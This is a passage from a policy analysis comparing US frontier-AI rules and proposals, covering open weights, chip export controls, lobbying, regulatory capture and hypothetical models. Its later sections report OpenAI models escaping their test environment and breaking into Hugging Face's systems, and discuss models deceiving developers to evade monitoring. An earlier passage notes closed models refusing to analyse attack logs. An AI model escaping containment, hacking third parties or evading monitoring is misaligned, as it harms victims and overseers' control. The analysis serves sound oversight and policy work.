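The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". On the Senate floor that day, Mark Warner tried to pass a bill that would have made some of them law immediately. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards, and given the board access to frontier models at least 45 days before release. Ted Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority.

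Amodei gave up little by signing the accord, because Anthropic already had most of the controls and went on asking for legislation. The accord was more useful to companies that wanted no law, since Johnson could point to it when reporters asked what Congress would do.

### The dispute over open-weight models

In July, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the leading American models. The administration began debating how to respond. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said his agency regarded Chinese distillation as theft of intellectual property. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, which costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch.

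Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. The report made the two companies' positions seem more alike than their own statements did. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness". Within days OpenAI signed the letter defending open weights, but Anthropic did not.

The letter appeared on July 24 with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI joined the following weekend, and by August 3 more than 270 companies and organizations had signed, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Huang promoted the letter in his first post on X.

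The signatories' economic argument was that customers can run an open model on their own computers, adapt it, keep their data private and avoid dependence on one supplier. Their safety argument was that researchers find more of a model's flaws when many of them can examine it. They conceded that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they thought the answer was to give defenders equally capable models.

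The attack on Hugging Face gave supporters of open models a good example. When the company tried to analyze the attackers' logs, commercial closed models refused because the material looked dangerous, so it ran open models on its own machines. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) describes the incident in its report on the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on July 27 to win support for open models as defensive tools. SpaceX's AI business was a founding member. The incident shows that defenders need models that will do security work, but a closed developer could also meet that need by placing fewer restrictions on verified defenders, as Anthropic does through Project Glasswing.

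Amodei replied the same day in a statement published by Anthropic, writing that the company was not seeking a ban on open-weight models as a category. He disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defenses would take years. He wanted models tested before release to settle such questions, and he also wanted chip controls and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

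This did not reassure open-model advocates. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, wrote that who didn't sign the letter was "far more interesting than who did", The Next Web reported. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers can study and modify open models much more freely than closed ones. Advocates also worry that treating distillation as theft could lead officials to restrict open models whose developers had copied nothing.

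OpenAI has warned Washington about distillation, yet it signed a letter that defends distillation as a normal technique. The two positions can be consistent, because the letter allows for action against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", but Congress would have to decide which efforts are unlawful.

Testing before release would also affect open and closed developers unequally. If testers find that a model can help make a virus more dangerous, a closed developer can add filters, watch for suspicious users or withdraw the model. An open developer has to remove the knowledge from the model itself or not publish it. This difference comes from the risk and does not by itself show that a test is unfair. But a regulator would have to judge an open model by what people could make it do after removing its safeguards, and some useful, popular open models might fail.

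A federal law could stop Meta or Nvidia from publishing a dangerous model much more easily than it could stop China's Moonshot. Washington could forbid American cloud companies to host Moonshot's model, but people could still download it elsewhere. Hassabis's plan would cover foreign and open models, but it doesn't explain how anyone would enforce that. Rules that reached only American developers would shift open-model users toward Chinese products without removing much of the danger.

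By September, Lehane was trying to separate frontier safety from open-weights policy. He wrote in his appeal to Congress that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and that most open models compete on cost, control and speed instead of at the frontier. That reasonably described most open models, but Kimi K3 had started the argument because it was close to the frontier.

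### Chip exports to China

Anthropic and Nvidia disagree most directly about chips. Anthropic wants to keep the most powerful ones out of China to preserve the American lead, which would give the United States time to slow down. Nvidia would lose sales under such a restriction. Huang has long argued that selling to China keeps its developers dependent on American technology, and that a ban helps Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei.

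Both arguments can be partly right. A ban probably does encourage China to build its own chips, but new chip factories take a long time to build, and Amodei is mainly concerned with the next few years. Model developers also have a commercial reason to support controls, which hold back their Chinese competitors and leave more chips for everyone else.

OpenAI agrees only partly with Anthropic. In 2025, OpenAI asked the government to stop capping how much computing power allied countries could buy, which would expand the market for American chips without opening it to China.

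The fight in Congress has centered on the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Lawmakers attach unrelated measures to it because Congress has passed it every year for more than half a century. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the House added the AI Overwatch Act in July, and that in September Nvidia and its competitor AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the bill's chip provisions. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, warned that Nvidia's profits could override national security.

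Nvidia's position weakened in November. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that spying allegations involving the company had made new limits more likely, and that lawmakers were considering three chip measures for the defense bill. On November 16, Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) described a new Commerce rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive.

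Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3 to attach three export-control bills to the defense bill. He gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The government currently allows case-by-case sales of the H200, which is one generation older.

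Both chambers still have to pass the final text, and Trump would have to veto the whole defense bill to stop the ban. If the ban becomes law, Anthropic will have won one of its requests before Congress has passed any rule on frontier models themselves. That request would be the easiest one for Anthropic to make, since Nvidia bears the cost.

### Campaign money

Leading the Future is a super PAC that campaigns against state AI rules. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give money directly to candidates. The group started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in many AI start-ups and signed the open-weights letter. The Next Web reported that the super PAC pledged $5 million in Florida's race for governor. Florida's attorney general had proposed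 criminal penalties for AI companies and a power to suspend their operations in the state.

Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, and the company was supporting state bills in California at the time. The Next Web suggests that the two positions are consistent if the aim is to choose which state rules pass. That is plausible, but a super PAC with several large donors may not share OpenAI's preferences on any one bill.

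Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and chip export controls and opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal standard. Money from the two leading developers, or their executives, therefore went to opposing sides of the argument over state law, which makes it hard to treat the leading developers as a bloc seeking one set of rules.

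### Do leading developers want rules that burden their rivals?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has used the term for scrutiny that would make it harder for competitors to release open-weight models. Mandatory audits and testing raise the same suspicion, because a company that can easily afford to comply with a rule may welcome it if smaller competitors can't.

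Many compliance costs are roughly fixed, so they weigh more on small companies. Suppose audits, reports and security reviews cost $20 million a year. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a developer earning $20 billion, 4% for one earning $500 million, and 40% for one earning $50 million. The Next Web points out that a large laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's September list, while a smaller one would have to build a department to comply. OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest scores on the 2023 White House commitments, which supports this point.

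The usual reply is that the proposals exempt small companies. Lehane wants the rules to cover a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", Hassabis would exempt everyone below the frontier, and Anthropic's plan has revenue and spending thresholds. A start-up that fine-tunes an existing model for hospitals would have no obligations under any of these plans. The burden would fall on companies just above the cutoff, such as a well-funded laboratory with few customers, but $20 million would be only 2% of the $1 billion spending threshold in Anthropic's plan.

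Exemptions by size help open-weight developers much less. Their problem is whether a rule lets them publish their models at all, which even a company as rich as Meta could face. Limits on distillation would also hurt developers that compete on price. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore more convincing on open weights and distillation than on audits or incident reports. As the law firm Mishcon de Reya wrote about Anthropic's proposals, the security concerns are credible, but restricting access may still favor large AI companies.

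Some requests would also bind the companies that made them. The Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in June, yet in November Amodei asked for a broader blocking power. A company that wanted regulation only to hurt its rivals would have had good reason to stop asking for such a power after June.

The June action also gave Anthropic a selfish reason to want a statute, because rules that give companies a right to go to court are better for business than an unexplained letter. The current arrangement may protect the leading companies more than a public law would, since they have seen the unpublished federal framework and some competitors have not.

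Self-interest shows more clearly in what the companies have tried to leave out of the law. OpenAI opposed a government veto over releases, and Anthropic's October draft let evaluators certify themselves. Both choices would make the law easier on the largest developers. This is also a form of regulatory capture, but through lenient rules rather than strict ones that burden rivals. Senator Brian Schatz made a similar point on the Senate floor when he asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of their share price.

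Opponents of regulation also have financial interests. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies build models, Microsoft rents out the computers that run them, and Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in companies that would have to comply. Axios found that a company's source of income helps predict its position on open weights, although Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, signed the letter.

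Congress can compare a proposal with requests from groups that have no product to sell. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the coalition that wrote to Senate leaders in September wanted stricter rules than OpenAI or Anthropic proposed in June. Few such groups have asked for testing without a veto or for self-certified evaluators, so lawmakers should be most suspicious of those two proposals.

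## The plans compared on the same models and the same incident

US rules and proposals for frontier AI since 2023 differ most in which companies they cover and who, if anyone, could stop a model's release. Representative Lori Trahan released only a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, so the July text is still the best source for its deadlines.

| | Who is covered | Who tests | Is testing compulsory? | Who can stop a release | Incident deadline | Effect on state law |
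|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | The 16 companies that signed | The company, with outside experts | No | Only the company | None | None |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | Developers using more than 10^26 FLOP | The company | No, but it had to report results | Only the company | None | None |
| California SB 53 | Developers using more than 10^26 FLOP; main duties above $500 million in revenue | The company, under its own framework | Yes, for large developers | Only the company | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Overrides local rules |
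| June 2026 order | Models above a classified hacking score | Federal agencies | No | Nobody but the company, under the order itself | None | None |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The "most capable" models; no figure | CAISI and the company | Yes, once CAISI is ready | Only the company | Not specified | Overrides state laws on the same risks |
| Anthropic's June framework | More than 10^25 FLOP, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | The company and an independent evaluator | Yes | An agency, perhaps only through a court | 15 days | Leaves state laws alone unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework |
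| FRONTIER Act | Developers using more than 10^26 FLOP, with more duties for bigger ones | The company; also a licensed verifier for the biggest | Yes, for large developers | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | July: overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incidents. November: stronger state laws survive |

### Model A: a model below the usual threshold

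Suppose a company trains Model A with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It earns $300 million a year from AI and spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research.

Anthropic's plan would cover Model A's developer. Model A used three times the compute threshold, and the company meets the spending test, though it earns too little to meet the revenue test. The company would have to publish a safety framework, report on its models' risks every six months and hire an independent evaluator.

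Executive Order 14110, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would not cover Model A, because it used only 30% of the compute they require. If it met the threshold, the company's finances would put it in the FRONTIER Act's large tier, which requires companies to hire an auditor every year. All later fine-tuning of Model A counts toward the total, but the company could add up to 7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the original training, before the bill applied. Executive Order 14110 had a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, so it would have covered Model A if the company had trained it mainly on such data.

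The June 2026 order could cover Model A if the model was good enough at hacking. OpenAI's blueprint might also require CAISI to evaluate it, because OpenAI wants a capability threshold for those evaluations. But OpenAI took most of its other requirements from state laws. If Congress also copied the states' compute threshold, Model A's developer might have to submit the model for testing without having to hire an auditor.

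If Model A is an ordinary chatbot, Anthropic's rules would bring little benefit, and compliance, at $20 million a year, would take almost 7% of its developer's AI revenue. If the developer had instead used a stronger model's outputs to train Model A to hack, a threshold of 10^26 would not cover it, even though it is the kind of model lawmakers worry about.

Under Anthropic's financial tests, Model A's developer would fall outside the rules if it cut its research spending by $200 million the next year, because it would no longer spend more than $1 billion. Model A would be just as dangerous as before, and customers could still be using it. The framework has no provision that keeps a developer covered for as long as its model stays in use.

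### Model B: a dangerous model a month from release

Model B used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and its developer has $20 billion in annual revenue. Suppose the developer finished training it on January 1, let employees start using it on January 10, and plans to release it on March 31. On March 1, the final tests show that Model B can break into power grid control systems, even with its safeguards on.

Under the 2023 commitments, the company would have promised to publish a report on Model B's abilities and limits, but it could have released the model on schedule. Under Executive Order 14110, officials would have known about the training run in advance and had a right to the test results. But under the quarterly reporting that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, they might not have received a result from March 1 until after the release. Either way, the order gave them no power to stop the release.

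SB 53 would require the company to follow its own safety framework. If the framework prohibits releasing a model that can attack power grids, releasing one would break the law. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which the company earns in about 26 minutes. The company could also weaken its framework on March 1 and wait until March 31 to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. This concern is realistic because ARI wrote in August that all three leading developers had retreated from or worked around their own safety commitments in the previous two years.

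If the company took part, the June 2026 order would give federal agencies up to 30 days to review Model B, so a review that began on March 1 could last until March 31. Trusted partners would get access next, which would probably delay the public release. If officials found the danger, they could ask the company to wait, as they did with GPT-5.6, or the Commerce Department could send an export letter like the one Anthropic received.

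The government might therefore stop Model B, but the company could not know in advance what standard it had to meet or how to appeal. In an August 3 letter, five senators asked the administration to explain both (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They also asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak or a fixable flaw from an unacceptable capability. That distinction could determine whether Model B needed a two-week repair or stayed off the market.

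OpenAI's plan would add a compulsory CAISI evaluation. OpenAI does not specify a time limit, but if Congress allowed 45 days from March 1, CAISI would have until April 15. CAISI might recommend that Model B refuse hacking requests from anyone the company had not vetted. The company could reject that advice and release the model anyway.

The blueprint may restrain the company somewhat more than this suggests. OpenAI also wants developers to "implement appropriate safeguards" and face "enforceable consequences" if they neglect their safety obligations. An agency could argue that releasing Model B broke this rule. But OpenAI does not say which agency would enforce the rule, and nobody could block the release while the dispute continued.

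Anthropic's plan provides stronger remedies, but it might not give the agency early warning. The company releasing Model B would have to describe its test results in a system card at release, but would not have to send them to the agency sooner. If its last six-month risk report came out in December, the next would not be due until June. The agency might therefore learn of the danger on March 31, at the same time as the public.

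The agency might be able to act earlier if an evaluator or employee told it about the tests. Its power applies to models "as deployed", and Anthropic uses "internal deployment" for models that a developer's own staff use, so the agency could argue that the company had deployed Model B on January 10. How quickly the agency could get an order would depend on whether Congress allowed provisional restrictions or made it win a lawsuit first.

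The FRONTIER Act has the clearest procedure for stopping Model B before its release. The developer would be in the top tier if it had also spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, which is likely for a company of this size. It would therefore have a licensed verifier. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, or by March 4 in this example. If the Secretary then decided there was no time for advance notice, the case could go like this:

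- March 6: The Secretary serves a provisional order on the company, and the release is off.
- March 16: The company asks for a hearing on the last day it can.
- April 15: The Secretary must decide the outcome of the hearing.
- April 20: The provisional order lapses, so the Secretary issues a final order that day to keep Model B off the market.
- July 19: The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it.

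The company could speed this up by asking for a hearing. If it asked on March 6, the Secretary would have to decide by April 5, and the provisional order would lapse no more than seven days later. The company could also fix the model and apply to have the order lifted. The Secretary would have 14 days to answer and would have to lift the order if the danger was no longer imminent. If the company applied with a good fix on April 25, it could therefore have permission to release Model B by May 9.

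This comparison assumes a very large danger. If the worst plausible attack would cause $400 million in damage and hurt nobody, Model B's risk would not meet the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, so the Secretary could not use the emergency power. Whether the corrective orders in Trahan's November summary would cover smaller dangers depends on text she had not yet released.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

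In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI identified its models as the source on July 21, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

SB 53 was the only one of the three state frontier laws in force. It probably did not require a report, because loss of control of a model counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI might still have had to report the attack to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days if the models had deceived the company to get around its monitoring and had materially increased catastrophic risk. The law has an exception for tests designed to provoke deception, so this duty would also have depended on the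 purpose of OpenAI's test.

Anthropic's June framework has the same gap, because it also counts loss of control only if the model causes death or injury. A developer would probably describe an attack like this one in its next risk report, but that report could be almost six months away.

OpenAI's blueprint limits reporting to deployed models, but that limit might not have excluded the hack. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) attributes the hack to ChatGPT 5.6, and the administration had approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 by July 8. A regulator could argue that a model counts as deployed if the public can use it, even if the incident happened during a private test. OpenAI could reply that the test version was a separate system. OpenAI's September proposal would avoid this dispute, but only for notices to victims.

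The FRONTIER Act would probably have required the developer to report the incident to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours. Its rule on loss of control has no exception for tests. The developer would also have had to state whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Hugging Face could have filed its own report without waiting for OpenAI, although officials would not have had to review it.

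The bill's 72-hour deadline would run from when the developer had good reason to believe an incident had occurred. If OpenAI had reached that point on July 16, its report would have been due on July 19, two days before it publicly identified its models. A 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 31.

The older regimes would have done less. Companies that signed the 2023 commitments promised to share information about dangerous capabilities with governments, but set no deadline. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report test results, and those reports might eventually have included this incident. The June 2026 order has no rule on incidents.

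Members of Congress had to ask for details instead. Representative Suhas Subramanyam and other lawmakers wrote to OpenAI on August 10, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). LaCasse reports that Senator Josh Hawley wanted answers to his 16 questions by October 1. That deadline was eleven weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure.

No rules in force in July clearly let an official order OpenAI to change how it tested its models. An export letter like the one Anthropic received restricts access by foreign nationals, so it would not have stopped American employees from running the same test.

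Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could have ordered an extra assessment of OpenAI after the incident. The Commerce Secretary could also have suspended development or internal use of the models, but only after determining that they posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack did little damage, so the Secretary would have needed other evidence of what the models might do next. A corrective order requiring OpenAI to improve its containment would have fit the problem better than a suspension.

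The July version of the bill would also have created a risk for incident reporting. It would have preempted California's rules, and *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that nothing in the text makes that preemption depend on the federal duties. If a court struck down the transparency section, which includes the incident rule, states might still be unable to enforce their own rules. Trahan's November change would greatly reduce this risk by letting stronger state laws stand.

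A separate House bill shows how easily a law can miss this kind of incident. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. Politico's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled* (2026) reports that it would let the Department of Homeland Security order large AI companies to slow or shut down dangerous models. Ignoring an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day, twice the maximum in the FRONTIER Act.

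The sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger. But TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* notes that an incident generally has to occur outside red-teaming or other structured testing to count under the draft, so the attack might not have qualified. The draft was dated July 13, before the attack became public, which probably explains why it doesn't clearly cover the attack.

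The exception makes sense for sealed environments, where testers provoke bad behavior deliberately and a company should not face a shutdown order each time a model misbehaves. That reasoning no longer applies once a model reaches someone else's computers.

### Harm before release

Many of the duties in these plans begin when a company releases a model. By then, employees of Model B's developer would have been using it for 80 days. If Model B had broken into another company's systems on February 1, its developer would not yet have had to publish a system card under Anthropic's plan or a transparency report under the FRONTIER Act. CAISI might not have begun the test that OpenAI wants to require.

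OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations triggered by deployment "alone may not provide governments with sufficient visibility", but it does not say how often its proposed assessments of internal models would happen. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would report on a company every six months. The company could train and replace a model between reports, although the verifier would also monitor the company during that time.

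Rules on development also need a starting point, and a compute threshold makes that harder to set. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, but the bill defines a frontier model by the compute already used. If Model B's training took 100 days at a steady rate, it would have passed 10^26 FLOP on about day 50. So an escape on day 40 might not have been a reportable incident, although a court could read the definition more broadly.

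Model A would never have reached that point. If it had attacked Hugging Face without hurting anyone, none of the seven regimes would clearly have required a prompt report to the government. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would not have covered the model, and Anthropic's plan would have covered the model but probably not the incident.

One option is to require tests earlier. In November, Amodei asked for risk assessments at the start of training and internal use, which would help officials learn about dangerous abilities before a company relied on them. But the July attack happened during a test, so a rule that only required more testing would not have prevented it. Evaluators often need versions of a model with weaker safeguards, and those can do more harm if they get out of the test environment.

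The tests therefore need their own safety rules, such as the containment rules Subramanyam wanted to add to the FRONTIER Act. Congress could, for example, require a developer to keep test machines off the internet and have an outside expert check the barriers before it tests a model's hacking ability. Anthropic would require evaluators to protect the models they are given special access to, but its security rules mainly cover theft and attacks by people and do not specifically address a model breaking out.

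Regulating development has drawbacks too. A model changes constantly during training, and researchers see many small failures that they fix the same day. If companies had to report every failure, officials could miss the serious ones, and the reports would contain secrets that competitors and foreign governments want.

Unauthorized access to an outside system would be a much narrower trigger. It would apply regardless of whether the model is on sale, how much compute it used or whether anyone was hurt. OpenAI's September proposal uses roughly this test to decide when a developer must notify a victim. Congress could use the same test for reports to the government, with the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline. Defense One reports that Ian Reynolds, who manages AI public policy at Hugging Face, also wants more standardized disclosure so that other organizations can better withstand such attacks.
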